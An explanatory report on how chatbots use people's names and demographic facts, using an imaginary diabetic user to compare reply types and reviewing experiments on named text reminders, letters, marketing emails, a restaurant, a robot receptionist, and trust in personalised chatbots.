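# Chatbots that use people's names and demographics, and how people respond

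## How a chatbot uses a name and demographic facts

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person in text or speech. Shops and banks use chatbots to answer customers, health services use them to coach people through diets and low moods, and general assistants such as ChatGPT handle a wide range of requests. Many chatbots address users by name, and some also adjust their messages to a user's age, gender, ethnicity, education or other demographic facts. Designers hope that people will pay more attention to a message that seems to concern them, trust it more and act on it. These responses don't always occur together, since a user can like a chatbot without trusting it, or trust it without changing their behavior.

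*Evaluation of the Current State of Chatbots for Digital Health* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two main chatbot designs, scripted and AI. Scripted chatbots follow rules that a designer wrote in advance and often let the user answer only from a menu, while AI chatbots take free text and compose a reply. Most AI chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Xue and colleagues tried 36 free health chatbots and counted 19 scripted ones and 15 AI ones. Of the 36, 23 asked for the user's name, nine for gender and eight for age, while ten asked for no personal information. The survey stops in March 2023, and language models have become much more common since. Scripted chatbots still matter for interpreting the experiments, because a researcher who wants every participant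 to see the same words cannot easily get that from a language model.

An imaginary user, Amina, illustrates the differences. She is 58, her doctor has just told her that she has type 2 diabetes, and she asks a chatbot what she should eat.

### How a name gets into a message

A scripted chatbot inserts the user's name into lines its designer wrote in advance. The bot first asks for a first name, as the mental health chatbot Woebot does right after introducing itself, and stores whatever the user types. When the script reaches a line such as "Hello, [first name], shall we look at your meals?", the software replaces the placeholder with the stored name. Every user with a stored name sees it at the same places in the script, and the rest of each line stays the same. If a user mistypes their name, the typo appears in every greeting.

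Addressing users by name is an old and common technique. In *A systematic review on eHealth technology personalization approaches*, ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024) reviewed 412 reports on health technology and gave "Welcome Kate!" as their example. They counted 41 uses of identifying information, a category that also includes a doctor's name or a line reminding users that they have diabetes.

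Each time Amina sends a message to a chatbot built on a large language model, the product assembles one long text for the model: the company's standing instructions (the system message), anything the product has stored about her, and the conversation so far. The model then generates a reply from all of this text, and her name can appear anywhere in it. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes three ways a name gets there. Users may give their name in the chat, for instance by pasting in a CV. They may write it in their custom instructions, a setting where they describe themselves and how they want the model to respond. Or it may come from memory, a store of facts about the user that the product adds to the model's input in later conversations. At the time, the user's name was the most common item in ChatGPT's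 memory, and ChatGPT had access to a name in roughly 15% of a user's chats.

OpenAI has since added more ways for ChatGPT to get a user's name. In January 2025 it added a settings field labeled "What should ChatGPT call you?", next to one for the user's occupation, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new customization options are exactly what I've been waiting for*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that, under some settings, ChatGPT may now also use the name on the account if it is relevant to the request. The 15% figure is therefore probably too low by now, though that OpenAI page doesn't give a newer one.

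A chatbot that receives a user's name may not use it in the reply. Eloundou and colleagues printed the system message that accompanied custom instructions in their tests. It states that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, and instructs the model to consider how closely a request relates to the profile and to mention the profile only if the link is direct. If Amina's profile consists of "My name is Amina", a model that follows this instruction should answer her question about food without greeting her. A different company could instruct its model to open every reply with the user's name. Whether the name appears also depends partly on chance, since the same model can produce different replies to identical input.

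The difference between scripted bots and language models matters when comparing studies. A researcher can add a name to a scripted bot's messages and know that nothing else has changed. A language model takes the name as input, so the name can change the advice as well as the greeting, even when the reply doesn't include the name.

### How demographic facts get in

Amina may tell the chatbot, "I'm a woman of 58." The chatbot may already have these facts from a sign-up form, a medical record or its memory. Or it may infer them from a demographic cue, which is anything in the conversation that hints at a user's group, such as a name, a dialect or a mention of grandchildren. Xue and colleagues similarly distinguished chatbots that adapt to what users tell them outright (15 of the 36) from those that work from indirect evidence (ten of the 36), for example by using the conversation history to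 pick a good time for reminders.

Inference is the least reliable of these routes. Eloundou and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably infer demographic attributes from a name. A woman called Amina may or may not be Muslim, may or may not fast, and may have grown up in Lagos or Leeds.

A scripted system applies if-then rules to the facts it has, such as "if the user is female and over 50, show message B." These rules can also use facts that are not demographic. Happy Me, an obesity-prevention app described by ten Klooster and colleagues, sorts its users into four groups by how ready they are to change their eating and sends each group its own messages. People who are only thinking about change get reasons to start, while those who have already started get help keeping it up. Across the 576 approaches that ten Klooster and colleagues reviewed, designers sorted people by behaviour most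 often (269 times).

A language model usually has no such rule. When the input includes the words "58-year-old woman", patterns the model learned in training determine whether and how the reply changes. Without a written rule, it is hard to check the effect in advance.

Companies also restrict which facts their products carry from one conversation to the next. By default, Anthropic's chatbot Claude does not save health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs or gender identity to memory, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can switch such topics on, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of someone with a gluten allergy who wants recipe suggestions. OpenAI is less restrictive and warns users that sensitive information they share can appear in ChatGPT's memory. Within a single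 conversation, Amina's diabetes and her fasting remain in the input because she typed them there. If she opened a new chat in Claude, both would be missing from memory unless she had opted in, so the default that protects her privacy also withholds the facts that would most improve an answer about food.

### What tailoring consists of

Health researchers were individualising leaflets well before language models existed, and most of the terms for the practice come from their work. In *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health*, Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues (2008) use "tailoring" for any method of individualising messages for their receivers in the expectation that they will work better. They wrote that results so far had been generally positive but inconsistent, partly because "tailoring" covered quite different things. They distinguished three strategies: personalisation, feedback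 and content matching.

Hawkins and colleagues use "personalisation" to mean signalling to people that a message is for them. Designers can include the person's name, which Hawkins and colleagues call identification. They can claim that someone prepared the message specially ("I put this plan together just for you"), which raises the expectation of a customised message, whether or not the claim is true. Or they can place the information in a setting the person will recognise, which is called contextualisation. Advice on diabetes for Amina, for example, might mention cooking for grandchildren. None of these tactics has to change the advice. Designers do not use the three equally. In *A Scoping Review of Tailored Self-management Interventions among Adults*, which covers programmes for people with conditions that impair mobility, several interventions framed their content by age, cultural background,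 surroundings or type of impairment, and none of them raised expectations.

Feedback gives people information about themselves. Suppose Amina has mentioned that she drinks three cups of sweet tea a day. In descriptive feedback, the chatbot repeats this back to her. In comparative feedback, it compares her intake with other people's. In evaluative feedback, it judges her intake, perhaps by saying that this is a lot of sugar for someone with diabetes.

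Content matching selects what a message says according to the factors that drive a person's behaviour: what they know, what they expect to happen if they change, what they believe other people do or approve of, how confident they feel, and what skills they have. If Amina knows that sugar is a problem but doubts she can give up sweet tea, another fact sheet about sugar will not help her much, but a manageable first step might.

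Real messages usually combine personalisation, feedback and content matching. CDC's *This Just In…*, a research bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, analyses a sample message to a parent who exercises too little. The opening reference to information the parent has provided and the mention of two young children are both personalisation, though the message never uses the parent's name. It gives descriptive feedback by restating the parent's shortage of time and fear of injury, and matches content by listing ways around those two obstacles. According to the bulletin's summary of Hawkins and colleagues, personalisation more often affects whether and how people process a message, while feedback and content matching have more effect on what they do afterwards. If that is right, using a name alone should improve attention more than diet.

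### Conflicting meanings of "personalisation"

Other researchers use the same words differently, sometimes in opposite ways. Ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, collected 28 definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalisation from the literature and from interviews with ten researchers. Some researchers treat personalisation as one form of tailoring. Others use "tailoring" for groups and "personalisation" for individuals, while still others use "tailoring" for individuals and "targeting" for groups. Ten Klooster and colleagues propose that tailoring applies if-then rules about groups, while personalisation either inserts a user's information directly, such as a name, or adapts to inferences about that individual.

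In *Mitigating Issues With/of/for True Personalization*, Oinas-Kukkonen, Pohjolainen and Agyei (2022) call it "fake personalization" when a service offers nothing personal beyond the user's name. They call personalisation weak when it fits a message to a group and strong when it fits content or features to the individual. They concede that fake personalisation seems to influence consumers, because people respond to how personal a service seems to them.

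The disagreement over terms makes pooled results harder to interpret. In *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023) pooled trials of tailored messages, and their entry criteria accepted both mentioning a participant's name and giving feedback on performance. *Combining Users' Needs With Health Behavior Models* groups first name, age, gender and hometown under personalisation. An average over "tailored" or "personalised" messages can therefore cover anything from a greeting to a full plan, so a reader who wants to know about names has to check what each message contained.

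From here on, this report uses "personalisation" in the narrow sense that Hawkins and colleagues gave it, but mostly relies on three more exact terms. Name use is addressing users by name in a message, whether or not anything else in the message changes. Demographic tailoring is changing a message's wording or content according to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, education or similar group characteristics. Content matching is choosing what a message says based on the user's own beliefs, behaviour or situation rather than their group.

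### Five replies to Amina

These terms describe quite different replies to Amina's question. Suppose she has told the chatbot about her three sweet teas and her habit of eating very little before evening. She has also said that she cooks one evening meal for six people, and that her household eats rice from a shared platter and fasts from dawn to sunset during Ramadan.

| Type of reply | What the chatbot might write | What it uses |
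|---|---|---|
| Generic | "With type 2 diabetes, eat more vegetables and beans, and cut down on sugary drinks and white rice." | Her question |
| Name use | "Amina, with type 2 diabetes, eat more vegetables and beans, and cut down on sugary drinks and white rice." | Her first name |
| Demographic tailoring | "Many women in their late fifties find their weight harder to control. With type 2 diabetes, eat more vegetables and beans, and cut down on sugary drinks and white rice." | Her age and gender |
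| Content matching, from her habits | "You drink three sweet teas a day and eat mostly at night. Start by halving the sugar in the tea, and move part of your evening meal to midday." | What she said she eats and drinks |
| Content matching, from her household | "Keep the shared platter, but fill half of it with vegetables and lentils. Well before Ramadan, ask your doctor whether fasting is safe for you and whether your medicine needs to change." | How her family eats and fasts |

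The first three replies contain the same advice. The demographic one also presents it in terms of her age and sex, which may not suit her, since many women of 58 have no trouble with their weight. Demographic tailoring can also change the advice, for example by giving every woman over 50 a paragraph about bone health, but it still relies on what is typical of a group.

The household reply is culturally tailored in one sense, but every fact in it came from Amina. A chatbot that brought up Ramadan because of her name would be guessing from a demographic cue, and it could not have learned about the platter or the six people from a group label. Researchers distinguish two ways that designers adapt material for a whole community. Surface adaptation fits the language, names, pictures and examples to the group, while deep adaptation fits the content to the group's values and its understanding of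 the illness.

The table also shows how an experiment can fail to isolate the effect of a name. Comparing the generic reply with the name-use reply does isolate it, because the two differ only by the name. If researchers instead added "Amina" to the start of the household reply and compared that with the generic one, they could not tell whether a better result came from the name, the advice about the platter, or the evidence that the chatbot had taken in what she wrote. Commercial products that combine a name with memory raise the same difficulty.

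### What researchers measure

Perceived personal attention is the user's sense that a message was meant for them and that the sender noticed them. Researchers usually measure it by asking participants to rate how much they agree with statements about it. Amina might well rate the reply that uses her name higher on this measure than the generic one, even if she learns nothing new about food from it.

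Trustworthiness covers the qualities a user sees in the chatbot, which researchers commonly divide into competence, benevolence and integrity. For Amina, these are whether it understands diabetes, has her interests at heart and is honest with her. Trust is her willingness to rely on it, for instance by changing her meals on its advice without first checking with a nurse. She may think the chatbot competent and well-meaning and still refuse to use its advice in decisions about her medicine. Many questionnaires don't clearly separate trust from trustworthiness, so the wording of the items is worth checking whenever a study reports an effect on "trust".

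Disclosure is what users tell the chatbot about themselves. Researchers can ask people how willing they would be to reveal something, or measure what they actually reveal, such as whether Amina admits to skipping her tablets. Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or intends. Behaviour is what they then do, such as whether Amina cuts the sugar, keeps a food diary or comes back to the app next week. Behaviour is the hardest of these to measure, and a stated intention to eat better is a poor substitute for it.

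Xue and colleagues found that health chatbots with more personalisation features had higher star ratings in both the Apple and Android app stores. They defined personalisation broadly, including features such as adapted content, reminders and display settings. The ratings are some indication of user satisfaction, but the finding is only a correlation, and apps with many of these features may also be better in other ways.

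### How to read the numbers

Suppose researchers send the generic reply to 100 people and the same reply with the person's name added to another 100. A week later, 40 people in the generic group and 50 in the name group have kept a food diary.

Going from 40% to 50% is an increase of 10 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 25%, not 10%.

An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, where odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the name group the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. In the generic group they are 40 to 60, or about 0.67, so the odds ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the name group was less likely to keep the diary. The name group was 25% more likely to keep the diary, not 50% more likely, as a ratio of 1.5 might suggest. The odds ratio also doesn't show how common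 the behaviour is. If 2% of the generic group and 3% of the name group had kept a diary, the ratio would again be about 1.5, although the difference would be only one percentage point.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a result is because of chance. If researchers ran the same study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the food diaries, the interval around the 10-point difference runs from roughly −4 to 24 points. Because it includes zero, the data are consistent with a sizeable benefit, no benefit, or slight harm. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 14 points and exclude zero. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so for odds ratios the question is whether the interval includes 1.

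Eloundou and colleagues had a language model rate gender stereotypes in chatbot replies before and after the final stage of training, then fitted a line relating the two sets of ratings. Its slope was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.24. The whole interval is far below 1, the slope that would have meant the final stage made no difference.

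## What adding a name does on its own

Most experiments that add a name and change nothing else used text messages, letters or emails. A few used waiters, and one used a robot. Many studies of names don't isolate the effect of the name. Lim et al. (2023), for example, compared retailers that identify a customer's order by name with retailers that identify it by number. If customers prefer the name, they may enjoy hearing it or dislike being identified by a number.

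### Why a name might work

Researchers have offered three explanations, and they predict different results.

The oldest finding is that people notice their own name. In 1959 the psychologist Neville Moray played participants two streams of speech, one in each ear, and asked them to follow one and ignore the other. People take in very little of the ignored stream, but some notice their name in it. FORRT's *Attention in Dichotic Listening*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Röer and Cowan in 2021, and counts it as successful, though only 29% of participants reported hearing their name. How many people notice their name depends a lot on the set-up. In *Are They Calling My Name?*, participants listened to one story while ignoring another, and all but one noticed their name in the ignored story.

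A name can also distract people. In *Attention capture by own name decreases with speech compression*, participants sorting words into categories were more than 100 milliseconds slower when they heard their own name at the same time. The delay shrank as the name was repeated.

Chatbots usually write the name, and the evidence on written names is more mixed. *Do I Have My Attention?* describes an experiment by Gronau and colleagues in which people had to report a colour and ignore any names on the screen. Their own name slowed them down when it was the coloured text they were looking at, but when names appeared above or below a coloured box, it had no more effect than anyone else's.

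If a name works by drawing attention, it should help most where a message could easily be missed, as in a crowded inbox, and much less once someone is already reading. Amina opened the chatbot herself and is waiting for its answer, so the answer has her attention whether or not it starts with her name. The fifth use of her name in a conversation should also have less effect than the first.

The second explanation is that people read a message more thoroughly when something in it concerns them. If so, adding a name should help when the message makes a good offer, because closer reading makes the offer more persuasive, but not when the offer is empty. Other personal details, such as the person's employer, should also work about as well as a name.

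Third, people take being remembered as a compliment. Howard, Gengler and Jain (1995), in *What's in a Name?*, found that people agreed to buy something more often when the person asking had remembered their name. Forgetting the name did no harm. Participants saw being remembered as a compliment, which helped explain why they complied. Howard et al. (1997), in *The Name Remembrance Effect*, tested other explanations for why students comply more readily with a professor who remembers their names. The compliment explanation is that students comply to return a favour.

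Remembering someone's name is a compliment only if the person who remembered it could have forgotten. A professor with two hundred students could easily forget a name, but software that copies it from a database could not. The compliment explanation therefore predicts a sizable effect when a waiter or professor uses someone's name, but very little effect when an automated message does, unless the recipient believes a person wrote it.

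### Text reminders to trial participants

Medical researchers have run some of the cleanest tests of adding a name. They lose data when trial participants don't return questionnaires, so some experiment with their reminders. Each participant is randomly assigned to get the same reminder with or without a name.

Cureton, Marian and colleagues (2021), in *Randomised study within a trial (SWAT) to evaluate personalised versus standard text*, compared the two kinds of text among adults with shoulder pain, in an experiment called PROMPTS. They sent the texts on the day they posted the questionnaire, and the personalised version used whichever form of the name the person preferred, such as "Mr Smith" or "John". Mitchell, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *An embedded randomised controlled retention trial of personalised text messages*, texted knee replacement patients four days after posting the questionnaire,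 addressing them by title and surname. Cochrane, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of a personalised text message reminder*, used almost the same wording with older people in a falls prevention trial.

Two other teams sent text messages reminding people about a phone call. In *Personalised versus standard text message prompts for increasing trial participant response*, Herbert, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024) texted the caregivers of children who had just had surgery, as part of the MAGIC trial. In *Pre-notification and personalisation of text messages to increase questionnaire completion*, Coleman, Whitemore and colleagues (2021) texted pregnant smokers, and began the named version with "Hi" and the woman's name.

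| Experiment | People analysed | Responded, with name | Responded, without name | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cureton and colleagues, shoulder pain | 618 | 90% | 84% | 6 (0 to 11) |
| Mitchell and colleagues, knee replacement | 1,465 | 89.1% | 88.1% | 0.9 (−2.3 to 4.2) |
| Cochrane and colleagues, older people | 283 | 97.8% | 98.6% | −0.8 (−3.9 to 2.3), from the counts |
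| Herbert and colleagues, caregivers | 100 | 78% | 68% | 7.1 after adjustment (−10.2 to 24.4) |
| Coleman and colleagues, pregnant smokers, by phone | 189 | 51% | 62% | −11 (−25 to 3), from the counts |

PROMPTS produced the best result for names, and it is only just distinguishable from no effect. The name seems to have had more effect on whether people replied than on how fast. Of the people addressed by name, 60% returned the first copy of the questionnaire, against 52% of the others, but those who returned it took a median of seven days in both groups. The gap was larger among men (62% against 50%) than among women (58% against 54%). But Cureton and colleagues made that comparison only after the fact, and such differences often turn up by chance when researchers divide a sample into smaller groups.

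Mitchell and colleagues had more than twice as many participants and found almost no effect, though their interval includes a benefit of up to about four points.

Only two of the 144 older people who got the plain text failed to return their questionnaire, so adding a name could hardly have raised the return rate, a limitation that Cochrane and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a name also doubled the price of each text, from 4.8p to 9.6p, because it lengthened the message from 159 characters to between 166 and 178.

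The 10-point raw gap in MAGIC is a difference of only five people. In the named group, 39 of 50 caregivers completed a questionnaire, compared with 34 of 50 in the other group. The named group also had an advantage because 92% of them received their text as planned, compared with 84% of the others. Herbert and colleagues had hoped for 455 participants, but their host trial closed early after pandemic delays and problems with the supply of a drug.

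Coleman and colleagues got the one result that seems to count against names, but it doesn't establish that names put pregnant smokers off. They report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.44 for completing the questionnaire by phone (95% interval 0.22 to 0.87). The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.64, with an interval that includes 1. The adjusted analysis also dropped women with missing background data. For questionnaires completed by any method, including post and email, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.61 (95% interval 0.30 to 1.24).

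Cureton and colleagues pooled the three postal experiments, which included 2,366 people. People who got a named text were 1.02 times as likely to respond as the others (interval 0.99 to 1.05). In the two experiments that recorded reminder letters, people who got a named text were also somewhat less likely to need one (relative risk 0.84, interval 0.70 to 1.00). This 2021 analysis does not include the two phone experiments. In the raw totals from all five experiments, 1,155 of 1,313 people responded with a name (88.0%), compared with 1,156 of 1,342 without (86.1%). These totals count any method of completion for the pregnant smokers. The difference is just under two percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 4. This is a rough sum over very different groups, and a proper meta-analysis would weight the experiments more carefully. If names in text reminders have any effect, it is probably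 nearer to two points than to six.

### Letters, and how many people a trial needs

Scott and Edwards (2006), in *Personally addressed hand-signed letters increase questionnaire response*, pooled 14 randomised trials with 12,102 people, nearly all in the United States. The trials compared covering letters that addressed people by name with letters that didn't. In letters without a handwritten signature, using the name raised the odds of a reply by about a fifth (odds ratio 1.18, interval 1.03 to 1.34). Letters with both a name and a handwritten signature did better, with an odds ratio of 1.45 (1.27 to 1.66) compared with letters that had neither.

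The second figure doesn't isolate the effect of a name, since the signature changed too. But an earlier meta-analysis that Scott and Edwards cite found no advantage in handwritten signatures over printed ones, so perhaps people need both a name and a handwritten signature to believe that somebody wrote to them. That would fit the compliment explanation, but it's only a guess, since the two odds ratios come from separate comparisons.

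Scott and Edwards found no sign that the effect had faded over the decades, although they had expected it to as computers made it easy to print names on letters and people got used to seeing them. However, the newest trial in their analysis is from 1997, when named letters were much rarer than named emails are now. One trial found a strong effect in the opposite direction. It asked alumni about their addresses and jobs, and Scott and Edwards suggest that people may not want to see their name on a letter if they fear their peers will see their answers.

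When most people already reply, an odds ratio of 1.18 means only a modest rise in the reply rate. In PROMPTS, 84% of people replied to texts that didn't include their name, which is odds of 5.25. Multiplying by 1.18 gives odds of about 6.2, or a reply rate of 86%. So if names work as well in texts as they did in letters, an experiment like PROMPTS should find a rise of about 2 percentage points, about the same as the rough total from the five text experiments.

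How many people would it take to detect that? Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. (It is a coincidence that the response rate is also 0.84.) The part in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates. With the numbers filled in:

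n = 7.84 × [0.84 × 0.16 + 0.86 × 0.14] ÷ 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.2548 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 5,000

That's 5,000 people per group, or 10,000 in total. The five text experiments had about 2,650 people combined. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

With 309 people per group, PROMPTS had about a 10% chance of detecting a two-point rise. Mitchell and colleagues' study had less than a 25% chance. In MAGIC's original plan, Herbert and colleagues estimated that 455 people would be enough to detect a rise from 83% to 91%, but the formula gives about 540, or 270 per group.

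Small experiments also tend to overestimate effects. In a study the size of PROMPTS, a gap has to reach five or six points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is two points, every significant result will be at least double that. So the 6-point gap in PROMPTS and the 0.9-point gap in the knee experiment don't really conflict, because both would turn up now and then if adding a name has an effect of a point or two.

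An effect of two percentage points is too small for anyone to notice in their own behaviour, but it may still be worth having. Adding a name costs a few pence at most, and a trial with 5,000 participants would get another hundred questionnaires back.

### Fines and marketing emails

In a trial published in 2013, Haynes, Green and colleagues tested text messages asking people to pay overdue court fines. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of social policy, reports in its summary, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Alternative Text Messages*, that unpaid court fines in the UK came to more than £600 million in 2011. According to the trial's registry entry, *Collection of Delinquent Fines* (Gallagher et al., 2014), the researchers first compared texting with not texting, then compared different texts. IDP's *Do text messages help resolve the problem of late payment of fines?*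 gives a total of 5,450 people, though only some of them were in the comparison between a named and a standard text.

People who got a text with their name paid £20.87 on average, against £14.73 for those who got the standard text, according to J-PAL. J-PAL puts the effect of the name at £5.20 rather than the raw gap of £6.14, presumably because the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. Cureton and colleagues report that the named text also did better than one that stated the amount owed. J-PAL also says the courts could collect £860,000 in fines sooner each year, but that figure compares named texts with no texts at all, so it includes the benefit of sending any reminder.

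A gain of a third or more is far larger than any effect in the questionnaire experiments. This may be because the name gives recipients information. Someone who gets a nameless text demanding money can dismiss it as a scam or a mass message, but a text with their name suggests that the court knows exactly who owes the money. If this explanation is right, the effect doesn't depend on people feeling flattered, so it is weak evidence about whether "Hello, Amina" makes advice about food more convincing.

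Email experiments have much larger samples. *Personalization in Email Marketing* (Sahni, Wheeler and Chintagunta, 2018) reports experiments with three organisations, in which millions of people were sent emails. At one of them, a firm that sells courses for accounting and finance exams, adding the recipient's first name to the subject line raised the share of people who opened the email by 20%, from about 9% to about 11%, according to Chicago Booth's *Open This, [NAME]! Why Personalized Email Subject Lines Work*. Sales leads rose by about 30%, from 0.39% to 0.51% of emails, which is 12 extra leads per 10,000 emails. 17% fewer people unsubscribed. Adding the name also increased engagement at the other two organisations, the online marketplace MercadoLibre and Stanford University.

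strategy+business' *We Know Who You Are Is a Profitable Pitch* explains that the body of the email began with the recipient's name in both groups. Sahni and colleagues therefore compared emails that showed the name in the inbox with emails that showed it only after people opened them, so these numbers don't measure the effect of using a name versus not using one.

The attention explanation predicts a large effect there, and the figures mostly fit it. About two-thirds of the extra leads come from more people opening the email. The rest come from a somewhat higher share of openers becoming leads, which suggests that some of them also read more carefully. The exam firm also offered some recipients a discount, which increased leads only when the subject line contained the person's name. This fits the attention explanation too, since people apparently needed a reason to read the offer before it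 could affect them.

There is also good evidence that names aren't special. *Web Appendix to “Personalization in Email Marketing”* (2017) reports an experiment with 99,341 emails in which researchers added five words to the body, including the name of the recipient's employer. The subject lines were identical, and opening rates differed by no more than chance would explain, but leads doubled from 0.11% to 0.22%. The recipients already knew the firm had this information because it had written to their work address, so it is hard to explain the increase by saying they felt flattered to be remembered. The result fits the idea that people read more closely when a message mentions something about them, and it suggests that a chatbot could get the same benefit by mentioning a user's job in passing.

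These results may not hold over time or in other settings. Ariyh's marketing newsletter *How to personalize email subject lines* summarises a 2023 repeat of the subject-line experiment in Germany by researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. They emailed 3,521 university students about a careers platform, and 56.9% of those who saw their first name in the subject line opened the email, compared with 58.5% of those who didn't. They also asked 3,700 local politicians to fill in a survey, this time using the person's title and surname. Among the politicians who saw their name, 38.8% opened the email, compared with 34.7% of those who didn't, but seeing their name did not clearly make them more likely to click on anything.

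Ariyh's conclusion that first names in subject lines no longer work goes too far. If the two groups of students were about equal in size, the interval around the difference runs from roughly −5 to 2 points. This rules out a relative rise of 20%, which would be about 12 points at that opening rate, but not the absolute gain of under two points that Sahni and colleagues found. Most people ignored the exam firm's emails, while more than half of the students opened theirs anyway, so adding a name had less room to increase opens among the students. Ariyh itself points out that Germans may be less receptive to a first name from a stranger. I'd put more weight than the headline does on the politicians' result, where adding a name got more of them to open the email but had no further effect.

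### When a waiter or a robot uses the name

Names seem to have more effect face to face. Science Says' *When and how to call customers by name* summarises a paper that Srinivasa Raja, Cheng and Danaher of Monash University published in April 2026. At 127 tables in an Australian restaurant, customers whose server called them by name spent an average of $33.64 each, 17% more than the $28.67 others spent. They also accepted suggestions for extras about twice as often (48.4% against 22.6%). In the researchers' tests, using a name earlier in the conversation made people more likely to accept an extra, but using it in the offer itself did not, perhaps because customers could then see why it was being used. Using the name in every sentence also cancelled the gain.

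The restaurant study is less controlled than a text-message study, because the servers knew which customers they were calling by name and may have been friendlier to them in other ways too. With 127 tables, the size of the effect is also very uncertain. But its direction fits the compliment explanation, since a server has to make an effort to remember a name. UWM's *Using customer names pays off*, an interview about experiments with names on cups, similarly reports that people felt more respected when their cup had the right name and put the cup further away from themselves when the name was wrong.

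Other social signals can also change the effect of using a person's name. Walsh et al. (2022), in *Digital presence in service recovery*, asked people to react to a company's apology emails and found that a first-name greeting and a photograph of the employee could counteract each other.

The experiment closest to a chatbot used a robot receptionist with a silicone face that could smile, blink and hold eye contact. In *Smiling and use of first-name by a healthcare receptionist robot*, Johanson and Ahn had forty students at the University of Auckland each speak to the robot four times, imagining they were at their doctor's surgery. The students followed a script in which they checked in, asked about the wait, paid, booked another appointment and got directions to a pharmacy. In random order, the robot smiled and used the student's first name in one conversation, only smiled in another, only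 used the name in another, and did neither in the remaining one. A researcher behind the scenes chose the robot's replies, which were otherwise the same in each conversation.

The robot's smile raised the students' average friendliness score from 61.3 to 68.5 on a scale from 20 to 100. It also improved their attitude to the robot, made the robot seem more capable of thinking and feeling, and led the students to smile more.

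The name did almost none of this:

| What the students rated or did | With name | Without name |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness (higher is better) | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Attitude to the robot (lower is better) | 37.8 | 37.4 |
| Robot's ability to think and act | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| Robot's ability to feel | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Students' own smiles per conversation | 1.75 | 1.85 |

Only forty people took part, but each had all four conversations, so the comparison is more precise than the sample size suggests. Judging by the statistics for smiling, the name probably changed friendliness by no more than about 3.5 points in either direction. It could still have a small benefit, but not one as large as the smile's. The attitude scale includes a rating of how trustworthy the robot seemed, so the study also gives no sign that a name makes a machine seem more trustworthy.

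Only the rating of "humane" as opposed to "ruthless" changed (p = 0.022). Johanson and Ahn suggest that the name created some rapport. But their results list 18 such word pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about one will look significant by chance. The paper also describes both the name and the smile as increasing this rating, but reports their effects with opposite signs. That may only be a difference in coding, but it is another reason not to rely on the result.

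The students had just signed consent forms, so they had little reason to think the robot had remembered them. The same is true of Amina when a chatbot greets her by the name she typed a minute ago. If it also mentioned what she said last week, she would have more reason to feel it had noticed her.

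## Whether chatbots that use names and memory are trusted more

A personalised chatbot might greet Amina by name and then ask whether she managed to halve the sugar in her tea, a goal she mentioned earlier. Most researchers who study personalised chatbots have tested the use of names and memory together. People tend to rate these chatbots as kinder or more capable, but the largest experiment found no clear increase in trust.

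Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people often trust a chatbot because of how its designers built the conversation rather than because it has shown that it deserves trust. In their view, some design choices work by exploiting cognitive biases. Using a person's name and remembering details about them seem likely to be among these choices, since neither makes the chatbot's next answer more likely to be true. If their argument applies to both features, adding them should raise trust even when the answers stay the same.

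### Conversea

Lalot and Bertram (2024), in *When the bot walks the talk*, ran two pilot studies with 313 people and a main study with 1,001. Participants read example exchanges between users and Conversea, a chatbot the researchers had made up, and then imagined talking to it themselves, according to *Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025), an article for the University of Basel, where Lalot and Bertram work. The personalised version of Conversea, unlike the impersonal one, did things like address users by name and refer to previous conversations.

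Lalot and Bertram borrowed their model from research on trust between people. In this model, trust depends on how trustworthy the other party seems (its ability, benevolence and integrity) and on how trusting a person is in general. Trust then affects whether people intend to use the chatbot and would tell it personal things. Lalot and Bertram also measured anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in something that isn't human.

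| What participants rated | Personalised Conversea, compared with the impersonal one |
|---|---|
| Ability | Higher |
| Benevolence | Higher |
| Integrity | Not significantly higher |
| Human qualities | Higher |
| Trust | Not significantly higher |
| Intention to use it | Higher |
| Willingness to share personal information | Higher, according to Kern |

The disclosure result has the weakest support of these because it comes from Lalot's comments to Kern. The paper's abstract mentions only greater intentions to use the personalised version.

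Participants who thought Conversea had ability and integrity were also more likely to trust it. Benevolence mattered less, as long as the chatbot seemed to have the other two qualities. Personalisation made Conversea seem more benevolent but had no clear effect on its perceived integrity, which was more closely related to trust. Lalot told Kern that participants attributed these qualities to the AI itself and not only to the company behind it, so judgements of the company don't explain why trust didn't increase.

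It makes sense that perceived integrity didn't change. If a chatbot remembers Amina's sweet tea, she learns that it can keep track of facts and may feel that it cares about her. But she still doesn't know whether it would admit to not knowing how her tablets interact with fasting.

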